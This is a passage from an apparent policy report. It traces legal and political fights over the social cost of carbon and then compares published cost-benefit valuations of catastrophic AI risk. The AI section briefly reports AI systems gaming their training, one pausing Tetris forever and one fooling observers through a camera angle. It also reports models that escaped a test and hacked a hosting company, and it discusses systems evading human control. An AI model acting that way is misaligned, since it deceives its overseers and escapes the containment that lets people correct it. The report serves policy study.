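The first two rows barely changed. If the bureau had kept its 2016 estimate of methane damage, the repeal would have shown a loss of roughly $800 million to $1 billion. Instead it showed a gain, so here the official figure determined the result of a cost-benefit test. E&E News' *Trump slashed the social cost of carbon. A judge noticed* put the drop in estimated damage at a factor of 25. That is close to the ratio between the low ends of the two ranges, but the high ends differ by a factor of about seven.

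The bureau argued that President Trump's 2017 order required the change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that the order had withdrawn the working group's documents but "did not and could not erase the scientific and economic facts" behind them. She added that neither the order nor Circular A-4 directed agencies to ignore damage abroad.

The judge was most critical of how the bureau had replaced the figure. It had done so in a few months, without public comment or peer review, and explained the change in six pages. The bureau conceded that the new figure might understate the American share of the damage, and it had left out losses to American citizens, troops and companies overseas. It had also been promising a better estimate for almost two years, but she found no sign that anyone had begun one.

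Industry advocates said the judge had substituted her own judgment for the agency's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court's Ruling Against Trump Elevates Debate on Climate Metric* (2020). They have a point about her statement that economists had "soundly rejected" a purely domestic focus, since the economists Gayer and Viscusi defend one. Her criticism of the procedure is stronger, and it implies that a domestic figure might survive a legal challenge if an agency built it carefully and let outsiders review it.

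But a federal court in Wyoming vacated the 2016 methane rule on October 8, 2020, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *California v. Bernhardt*. Three weeks later the California court entered its final judgment vacating the repeal, so courts had vacated both presidents' rules.

### Why the states could not sue over the number itself

In 2021 two groups of states sued over President Biden's interim figure without waiting for an agency to use it in a rule. Louisiana and nine other states won at first. In February 2022 a federal judge barred the administration from using the interim values, on procedural and separation-of-powers grounds, and ordered it to return to basing its estimates on domestic damage and the earlier discount rates. The Fifth Circuit suspended the order 33 days later, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

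The Fifth Circuit dismissed *Louisiana v. Biden* in April 2023 because the states lacked standing, a concrete injury that entitles someone to sue. President Biden's order did not require any agency to use the estimates in a regulation, so publishing them had not by itself injured the states. A trial judge had already dismissed *Missouri v. Biden*, a suit by Missouri and eleven other states, for lack of standing in August 2021. The Eighth Circuit agreed in October 2022, calling the states' complaint a "generalized grievance," and the Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal a year later.

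Neither appeals court decided whether $51 was a sound estimate. The rulings also offer little help to anyone who wants the $190 figure restored. If publishing a value injures nobody until an agency relies on it, withdrawing one may not injure anyone either, so a state would probably have to wait for a particular rule and challenge that. Clark's memorandum ends with a standard clause saying that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

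### What courts have required, and how the 2025 memorandum responds

Courts have been most demanding when an agency puts dollar values on some effects and leaves carbon out. The Ninth Circuit objected to this in 2008, and a federal court in Colorado objected on similar grounds in 2014, after the Forest Service approved changes to coal leases. The Forest Service had counted the economic gains from the coal but said it could not quantify the climate costs. The judge wrote that the agency had "prepared half of a cost-benefit analysis", which Gonzalez Rogers later quoted.

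These decisions require agencies to treat costs and benefits consistently and to give reasons when they change methods. None prescribes a dollar amount or requires every rule to include a carbon value. Clark writes that his office and EPA know of no Supreme Court decision that requires agencies to quantify emissions or monetize the harm.

If an appeals court holds that a statute does require a dollar value, he also advises the agency to ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence," which means obeying a ruling in the case it decided but declining to follow it elsewhere. The law leaves some room for this because an appeals court's reading of a statute binds only the lower courts in its own region. For example, challenges to nationwide rules under the Clean Air Act go to the D.C. Circuit, which need not follow the Ninth Circuit. Whether an agency must put a dollar value on carbon can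 therefore depend on which court hears the case.

### The endangerment repeal in court

EPA's February 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding and the vehicle standards is now before the D.C. Circuit. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that the first challenge was filed on February 18. On April 22 the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but postponed scheduling the main briefs. One of the motions that followed was a request to suspend the repeal while the case continues.

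On July 29 about 20 states, joined by cities and environmental groups, asked for a 30-day pause. Their reasons, quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), concerned EPA's argument that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. They said EPA had relied in its proposal on the draft report by the Energy Department's five scientists, then substituted in the final rule a new analysis whose methods and data the public had not seen. In mid-August the court still had not scheduled the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes most climate policy.

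Menton suspects the challengers of stalling until a Democratic president could reverse course in 2029. The slow pace fits his theory, but their complaint about undisclosed methods is common in such cases, and Gonzalez Rogers had faulted the Bureau of Land Management for something similar.

The court may never consider the social cost of carbon, because EPA based the repeal on law rather than science, as Rives (2026) reports in *US EPA's tack for repealing endangerment rule hinges on legal case*. If the judges rejected EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, the agency would have to defend its futility argument or start again. Its decision to leave climate damage out of the impact analysis would also be easier to challenge.

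### Proposals to make the figure last

GAO recommended in 2020 that OMB make one federal body responsible for acting on the National Academies' advice. That body would have kept the estimates up to date with outside research. But a president could abolish a body that OMB had named, just as President Trump twice abolished the working group.

A schedule of updates has the same weakness. President Biden's 2021 order asked the working group for a regular review process by June 2022, but a later order ended that process. The Academies' five-year cycle would bind a later president only if Congress enacted it.

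Congress would then have to choose what to fix in law. A dollar amount is easy to enforce but soon goes out of date. If lawmakers had adopted the working group's $26 in 2010, new versions of the models would have made it outdated within three years. A required method lasts longer, though a president's appointees could still choose the inputs. The strongest protection would probably be an independent panel whose members serve fixed terms and must publish on schedule, combined with a requirement that agencies use the panel's figure or explain in the rule why they did not. Britain's carbon values have firmer support than the American ones because an act of Parliament sets the emissions targets they are based on.

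Members of Congress have tried both to restrict and to require use of the social cost of carbon. In 2013 the House voted to stop EPA from using the figure in certain energy rules, and in 2017 Republicans introduced a broader ban. Democrats proposed a Pollution Transparency Act that would have required agencies to use a common figure. None of these became law. A statutory ban would be as hard for the next president to undo as a statutory mandate.

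### Who kept a figure when Washington dropped it

Several states already had their own values when the first Trump administration abandoned the global figure. GAO found that the estimates used by California, Minnesota and New York came largely from the earlier federal ones. California's air regulator told the Bureau of Land Management that it still used the working group's values because they were the best available science. New York's value of $121 also came from the group's models, but with a central discount rate of 2 percent, which the state adopted before EPA did.

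Other states have put the practice into law. Colorado requires its utility regulator to consider the social cost of carbon when power companies plan new plants. A 2023 Minnesota law refers the state's regulator to the values in EPA's draft report. Minnesota has traditionally counted in short tons, which are about 9 percent lighter than metric tons, so EPA's $190 per metric ton is about $172 per short ton. The governor of Virginia included language on the social cost of carbon in a new energy plan, as Pope (2026) reported that October in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

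EPA's numbers also remain in circulation through the Cost of Carbon Project, which reproduces them in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* and urges decision-makers to use them. The central values are $210 for a ton emitted in 2025, $270 for 2040 and $410 for 2080, all in 2020 dollars.

Canada has followed the American estimates. Germany is more independent, though GAO found that it also bases its values on damage. Its environment agency recommended €180 for a ton emitted in 2016, or €640 if later generations' well-being counts as much as the present generation's.

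These governments can keep a number in use, but their decisions cover much less than federal rules do. A state regulator can tell a utility to use $190 a ton when comparing a gas plant with a wind farm, but it cannot use that number to set national fuel economy standards. Most of the states took their estimates from the federal government, so their values will gradually go out of date unless someone else pays for the research.

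### How the value of a statistical life lasted longer

Agencies also set the value of a statistical life without a general statute, but it has been far more stable than the social cost of carbon. The Department of Transportation used $5.8 million in 2008 under President George W. Bush, $9.1 million in 2013 under President Obama and $13.2 million for 2023 under President Biden. The first Trump administration left the approach in place. In the best-known attempt to lower a value, EPA counted the deaths of people over 70 at 37 percent less in an alternative calculation, but it dropped the idea in 2003 after public protest.

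The two choices that explain most of the swing in the carbon figure matter much less here. A rule on car brakes or workplace dust mainly saves people inside the United States, so there is little argument over whose deaths to count. It also saves most of them within a few decades, so changing the discount rate has a modest effect. The evidence is more direct too, since economists can observe how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Both parties also have a use for the number, because every administration has some safety rules it wants to justify.

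That stability has limits. In January 2026 news organizations reported that EPA would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on gas turbines. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions but its dollar values had suggested more precision than the science could support. Consistent with those reports, the impact analysis for the February repeal omits the health effects of dirtier air.

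EPA did this by no longer multiplying the value of a statistical life by the deaths that cleaner air prevents. It did not need to lower the value itself. The justification closely resembles Clark's argument about carbon, even though these deaths occur in the US and fairly soon. An administration can therefore use uncertainty to set aside even a much better established valuation, although carbon is easier to dispute than most harms.

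Dropping the health benefits could also affect more rules than dropping the carbon value. The Clean Power Plan, for example, passed a cost-benefit test even without climate benefits, but only because of its health benefits. Without either, the analysis would have had almost no benefits to weigh against the plan's cost.

The federal limit on soot in outdoor air has so far been more durable than the dollar value assigned to meeting it. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected challenges to the stricter limit that the Biden administration set and refused the Trump administration's request to vacate it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set that limit to protect public health, without weighing the cost, so the limit never depended on an official valuation.

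## How catastrophic AI risk has been valued, and which assumptions move the result

No government appears to have an official dollar valuation of catastrophic AI risk. The existing estimates come from economists and philosophers, who mostly start from the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to assess rules on car brakes and workplace dust. By this method, avoiding even a small chance of everyone dying is worth trillions of dollars. The scholars disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how much risk a given sum would remove, and these two assumptions affect the result far more than the discount rate does.

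### What official assessments of AI rules have counted

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three ways of regulating AI over ten years. The amounts are present values in millions of pounds.

| Option | Costs | Monetized benefits | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for existing regulators | 203 | 36 | −168 |
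| A legal duty on existing regulators (preferred) | 387 | 36 | −351 |
| A new regulator with binding rules | 7,567 | 57 | −7,510 |

The only benefit officials valued in pounds was extra profit for AI companies, which they expected because regulation would make customers more trusting. They expected the strictest option to reduce harm from AI the most, but they put no monetary value on that reduction, so the more protective an option was, the worse its net figure. To match the preferred option, the strictest one would have needed about £7.2 billion more in unmonetized benefits.

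In a case study, officials tried to price one harm, workplace discrimination. They started with an estimate that it costs Britain £127 billion, then assumed that AI caused 1 percent of this and that regulation would prevent a tenth of AI's share. This put the benefit of regulation at roughly £100 million.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training very large AI models, including ones that could evade human control, report quarterly on their safety tests and security. The department classed the rule as significant under President Clinton's order on regulatory analysis. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year but gave no dollar value for any risk the reports might reduce.

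The study behind the European Union's AI Act calculated only compliance costs, according to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*. Phillips-Robins had already observed in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value regulating misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

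### From one statistical life to everyone

The simplest unofficial valuation is a multiplication:

value = population × value of a statistical life × cut in the chance that everyone dies

At $10 million per statistical life, a one-in-a-thousand reduction in the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans is worth about $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of a year's US output. A one-in-a-million reduction is worth about $3.4 billion. A program that cost $1 billion would pass a cost-benefit test if it lowered the chance by one in 3.4 million, a change nobody could detect.

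The multiplication breaks down for large changes in risk. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, often about one in 10,000 in a year. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $1,000. A cut of ten percentage points would be worth $1 million a person, which most people do not have. The formula still works for a cut of one in a thousand, which comes to $10,000 a person.

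Another difficulty remains even when the change is small. A one-in-a-thousand chance that all Americans die means 340,000 deaths on average. The formula values this the same as 340,000 deaths in separate accidents, even though the accidents would leave a country with children and institutions. The Stanford economist Charles Jones acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that his model treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that many people feel the two should differ.

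Anyone who cares about later generations will think the formula undervalues extinction. A smaller effect may make its value too high, since people pay for safety partly to spare their families grief, and extinction would leave nobody to grieve. Economists can't measure either effect from wages or purchases, because no job pays workers more for accepting a higher risk of human extinction. The value of a statistical life also doesn't cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

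### What $400 billion might buy

Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against AI disasters, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They estimate that the package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, of which at most about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

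With a world population below 9 billion, at least five in nine Americans would die in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that for ten years at 7 percent leaves $646 billion, well above the package's cost.

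These inputs are deliberately cautious. If the cut in risk is instead 0.5 points, the value of a life $11.8 million and the discount rate 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion. The larger cut in risk raises the result fivefold, while the higher value of life multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

The assumed cut in risk also has less evidence behind it than any other input. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit present evidence, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That figure is plausible, but nobody has measured it. With their cautious inputs, the package fails the cost-benefit test if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. They also try valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000, a rough threshold from medicine, and get a benefit of $412 billion,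 barely more than the cost.

The AI portion is easier to justify. At the cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

### How much of GDP to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend each year until the danger has passed. He starts by comparing AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

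In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to later generations.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
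| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| $5 million per life | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One later generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

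The percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline case, spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, and GDP is about $85,000 a person:

cost per person = 15.8% × $85,000 × 10 years ≈ $134,000

benefit per person = 0.33% × $10 million ≈ $33,000

The cost is four times the benefit, probably because the model counts ten years of spending but only one year of the satisfaction people lose by consuming less. This makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. If the full cost is counted, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first and most productive dollar would return only about 40 cents. The random runs use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

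Spending 1 percent of GDP could still be worthwhile if it reduces risk more than Jones assumes. Under his baseline, the first 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction would cost about $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the same reduction would cost $400 billion, though their figure covers three kinds of catastrophe. By the simple formula, that reduction is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's cost but less than Jones's. They agree closely on the value of a life, so whether the spending passes a cost-benefit test depends on their 25-fold disagreement about the cost of reducing risk.

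Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid that disagreement by estimating what eliminating the risk would be worth. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. This willingness to pay is an upper limit on spending for complete safety, not a recommended budget, because no one can currently provide complete safety.

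### How much risk the benefits would justify

A rule that slows AI down also delays whatever good AI would do. In his 2023 paper, Jones weighs the two by asking how long a society should use a technology that raises growth but might kill everyone. It should continue as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. For Americans today the multiple is about six. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the left side is 6 percent and society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

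As people grow richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, so at some point even the 1 percent risk is too high. That point depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value, which is η in the Ramsey formula. The row for η = 1.24 applies Jones's equation to EPA's central value for carbon, which he didn't use.

| η | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
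|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.24 | 14 | 4 | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Longer lives affect the acceptable extinction risk more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, with η at 2, a society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the limit would rise to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Giving more weight to the future can then raise the acceptable risk, to as much as 91 percent in one extreme case, whereas with carbon it increases the estimated harm.

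These models use an average person, so they leave out who gains and who loses. *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper from April 2026, describes households that can't buy shares in private AI companies and so can't insure themselves against losing income to AI. These households may reasonably want to stop AI development even when it would make society as a whole richer.

Some of the newest work doesn't convert the risk into dollars. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan measures the AI services customers lose when a company moves computing power to safety research. In the main scenario, they lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets a limit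 on risk and looks for the way to stay under it that gives up the least, without deciding what a point of risk is worth. At $10 million per life, the 24-point cut would be worth about $816 trillion to Americans, or about 26 years of national output, but the formula isn't useful for a risk reduction this large.

### Which choices matter more than they do for carbon

Counting damage worldwide and lowering the discount rate explain most of the swing in the carbon figure. For AI the balance is different.

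| Choice | Carbon value | Value of reducing AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 7% | × about 17 | × 1.3 over five years |
| Worldwide instead of American harm | × about 7 | × 24, or about 4 if scaled to income |
| $16.5 million per life instead of $7 million | Affects deaths only | × 2.4 |
| Catastrophe risk of 75% instead of 1% | Not an explicit input | × 75, if policy removes a fixed share of the risk |

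The discount rate has little effect because many of the scenarios concern the next few years. A dollar of benefit five years away is worth 91 cents today at 2 percent and 71 cents at 7 percent. The rate matters more if later generations count. Suppose extinction also means losing an equally valuable generation every 80 years from now on. Including them all adds almost nothing to the loss at 7 percent and about a quarter at 2 percent, but multiplies it by 13 at 0.1 percent. At zero, the total has no limit. Shulman and Thornley reject this kind of argument as a basis for government policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk.

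The factor of 24 comes from valuing each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people at $10 million. If those values were scaled to local income, as in EPA's carbon estimates, the factor would be about four, because the United States earns roughly a quarter of the world's income.

The choice between counting domestic and global harm is also less likely to decide whether an AI policy passes a cost-benefit test. Most of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide falls outside the United States, but human extinction would kill every American, so even a purely domestic estimate is very large. But the choice can still matter in some cases. With their cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley find that a $1 trillion program to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than it gained, but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

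### Why the probabilities are so far apart

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from 1 percent or less to 75 percent. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosophers Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Jones uses a later study in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets.

| Source | Probability | Event | Period |
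|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe | Before 2070 |
| 2022 survey, median | 5% | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | None stated |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024, median | 5% or 10%, by question | Existential risk | None stated |
| Jones, 2025, baseline | 1% | Extinction | About a decade |
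| Gan, 2026, two scenarios | 25% and 75% | Permanent loss of human control | Mainly 18 months of rapid progress |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in definition and period. An existential catastrophe, for example, destroys humanity's long-term potential but need not kill everyone. Ord's 10 percent over a century is about 1 percent a decade if the risk is constant, the same as Jones's baseline. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, since Ord combined a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who expects such systems within a few years would put most of the risk in those years.

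The survey results also depend on how officials combine the answers and how the questions are worded. In the Grace survey, average answers were above 10 percent, higher than most of the medians. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording changed researchers' answers by an implausible amount. Gan describes the numbers in the scenarios as risk judgments, not estimated probabilities.

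Climate economists can extrapolate from records of deaths and harvests in hot years, but no comparable records exist for AI risk. A global catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley define has never happened, so they can't estimate its probability from past frequencies. For nuclear war, they can at least point to near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. Of the three risks they consider, they call the estimates for AI the most speculative.

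The available evidence on AI concerns how things could go wrong. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used the camera angle to make people think a robot hand had completed its task. Such cases show that training can produce behavior nobody intended. Using them to estimate the probability of catastrophe also requires estimating how capable later systems will be, whether developers will catch the problem, and whether anyone could stop a system that resisted. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes the step from misalignment to harm, arguing that Jones and others assume it without asking what a misaligned superintelligence would gain by harming people.

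An economist who doubts EPA's estimate of crop losses can replace it and rerun the model, but there is no agreed model for catastrophic AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main inputs as contested, and says this makes existing analyses hard to use for setting priorities or risk limits. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that experts write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate a probability and a loss for each. This would make the estimates easier to compare, but underwriters would have no record of past claims to check them against.

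Some economists conclude that officials shouldn't use probabilities here. Phillips-Robins quotes John Kay and Mervyn King, who believe that people can talk about such catastrophes "only in terms of stories". But he sides with Milton Friedman, who argued that people act as if they had probabilities in mind whether or not they state them. An official who allows a risky system to go ahead has in effect judged the danger small enough to accept. Friedman's argument is a good reason to write that judgment down, but it doesn't help the official choose between a probability of 1 percent and one of 75 percent.

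## Whether policy on catastrophic AI risk should rest on an official valuation

The history of the social cost of carbon suggests an argument against making policy on catastrophic AI risk depend on an official valuation:

1. Official valuations of distant or unprecedented catastrophes turn on assumptions that evidence can't settle.
2. The executive branch picks those assumptions and can reverse them without new evidence.
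3. An official valuation of catastrophic AI risk would share both traits.
4. Policy that rests on a valuation swings when the valuation does.

If all four premises hold, AI policy that rested on an official valuation would change with the presidency. That would be a serious defect, because companies need time to build safety teams and hire auditors, and no later president can undo a catastrophe. The defect alone would not settle whether to base policy on an official valuation, because a stable policy can also be wrong.

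Several authors compare climate with AI, but none of them argues from the political swings in the social cost of carbon, so the inference from those swings to AI policy is this report's own. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, uses climate change as his main example of a catastrophe whose probability nobody can quantify, and mentions runaway AI as another. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites climate as a precedent for regulating before anyone can measure the risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the two risks similar only in narrow ways, mainly because both could do irreversible harm.

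### Whether evidence could settle the assumptions

A student commentary from Temple Law School notes that economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon range from below zero to over $2,000 a ton, and concludes that the figure translates "political preferences into technical-looking numbers" instead of constraining them. That is too sweeping, because researchers now measure heat deaths and crop losses that earlier modelers had to guess. But most of the gap between $7 and $190 came from deciding whose losses count and how heavily to discount future losses, and data can only partly settle either question.

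For AI, the most contested input is the probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways to justify such a number. Forecasters can extrapolate from similar past events, but there are none. They can also rely on a theory, as astronomers do when they infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

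| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting specialists | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Track records can't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never reports a probability below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of telling them apart.

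Tokson replies that forecasters can split the question into steps that do have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and more capable species have driven others to extinction. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an overall estimate. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't narrow the range of estimates much. If each of three steps has a probability between 30 and 90 percent, the overall probability could be anywhere from about 3 to 73 percent.

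Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like this should change estimates of how well developers can contain their systems, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an escaped system would kill billions of people, so most of the disagreement remains.

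### Whether an AI valuation would be as easy to reverse

President Trump withdrew the carbon values twice without needing new evidence about the climate. Congress could take that choice away from presidents, but it has never done so for carbon.

A defender of an AI valuation could correctly say that the discount rate and the choice between American and worldwide harm matter less than they do for carbon. But a president would have more to adjust overall, because the value also depends on which probability is used. Replacing the forecasting specialists' median with the AI experts' median from the same tournament multiplies the value by eight.

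Even with better methods, somebody would still have to specify how large the loss would be and how much risk is acceptable. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updated estimates of AI risk, needs both because it defines risk as the expected size of the harm and gives each part of a system a "risk budget" it may not exceed.

The value of a statistical life has been steadier than the social cost of carbon. A new administration would therefore probably keep the official estimate of the loss from a given number of deaths, but it might change the probability assigned to that loss.

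### Whether policy would follow the number

This is the weakest of the four premises for carbon, because fuel savings or cleaner air usually covered a rule's cost regardless of the value assigned to carbon.

A rule against catastrophic AI risk would have fewer other benefits to justify it. If the government required developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, almost all of the benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe. Securing a model against theft has some ordinary commercial value, but many AI rules would resemble the limits on methane from public land, whose repeal looked worthwhile only with a lower estimate of climate damage.

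However, Gilson reports that Jones thinks even a 1 percent risk justifies "economically large and meaningful" action, because the possible loss is so large. A cheap measure can pass a cost-benefit test at nearly every probability in the forecasting tournament, so a change of administration need not affect it. The official probability matters most for expensive measures, such as slowing the development of new models.

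### Waiting until the estimate exceeds the cost

Suppose a government decides to act only when its official estimate of the benefit exceeds the cost:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of acting

One hypothetical policy is a long delay in training new models that would cost Americans $2 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $3,400 trillion. The table uses the tournament's medians as possible official probabilities.

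| Official assumptions | Value of the measure | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% risk, no discounting | $10.2 trillion | Yes |
| 0.38% risk, no discounting | $1.3 trillion | No |
| 3% risk, 50 years away, discounted at 2% | $3.8 trillion | Yes |
| 3% risk, 50 years away, discounted at 7% | $0.35 trillion | No |

A new administration could move from a row that supports acting to one that supports waiting without any new evidence. It could choose a lower probability of catastrophe, or assume that dangerous systems are decades away and use the 7 percent discount rate. If new evidence pointed to a greater risk, the administration could change another assumption and keep waiting.

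The same freedom allows an administration that favors regulation to act early. Acting too early is easier to correct than acting too late, because a government can repeal a premature rule but can't reverse an extinction. Delaying AI also does irreversible harm, though, if the delayed systems would have cured fatal diseases. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggests deferring a decision when data are lacking, but warns that delay has costs. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Cass Sunstein adds that agencies usually can't calculate those costs, because they lack the information they are waiting for.

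The problem comes from making the estimate a condition for action. Publishing an estimate doesn't by itself postpone anything.

### What a valuation would be useful for

A published valuation would make postponement easier to see. An administration that valued the measure at $1.3 trillion would have to state its 0.38 percent estimate of the risk, and critics could ask why it preferred that figure to 3 percent. Officials who just call the risk speculative don't have to answer that question. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, similarly argues that stating probabilities improves accountability. This argument works better for forecasts of AI progress, which observers can soon check, than for forecasts of extinction.

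Dollar values also make it possible to compare catastrophic AI risk with pandemics, nuclear war and ordinary hazards. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, said in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would remove "a disciplined way to reckon with" the loss from human extinction. He conceded that the usual expected-value method is harder to apply to extinction.

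Published estimates also help courts. The judge who struck down the methane repeal could compare the agency's new estimate with its old one and examine the reasons for the change. She would have had less to review if the agency had never published one.

The strongest reason for a valuation is that a harm without one can drop out of the analysis. Such an omission made the most protective option look the worst in Britain's 2023 assessment of AI regulation. Farber warns that "marginalizing" catastrophes in this way is dangerous even when they seem remote. In comments on the revision of Circular A-4, LawAI, a legal research institute, asked OMB to extend regulatory analysis to catastrophic and existential risks.

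An agency can get much of this benefit without an official probability. It can divide the cost of a measure by the size of the loss:

break-even cut in risk = $2 trillion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 1 in 1,700

The agency would then report that the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 1,700. Whoever approves or rejects the delay would still have to judge whether it lowers the chance by that much, but the agency's calculation would use the steadier value of life and leave out the disputed probability.

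Sunstein shows that an agency using break-even analysis should adopt a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, even if it doesn't know which benefit is likelier. If both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars, the agency can't use the method to decide. Modest safety measures for AI may resemble the first case, but a ban on the most advanced systems resembles the second.

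### Avoiding the worst outcome

Sunstein considers the maximin rule for cases where break-even analysis fails. Under this rule, the decision maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds and follow the rule, you take the second.

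Gardiner takes three conditions for using the rule from John Rawls: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about the extra gains from the riskier option, and faces a worst case that is hard to accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. He applied the rule to climate change and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein observes that the crops example now looks badly out of date.

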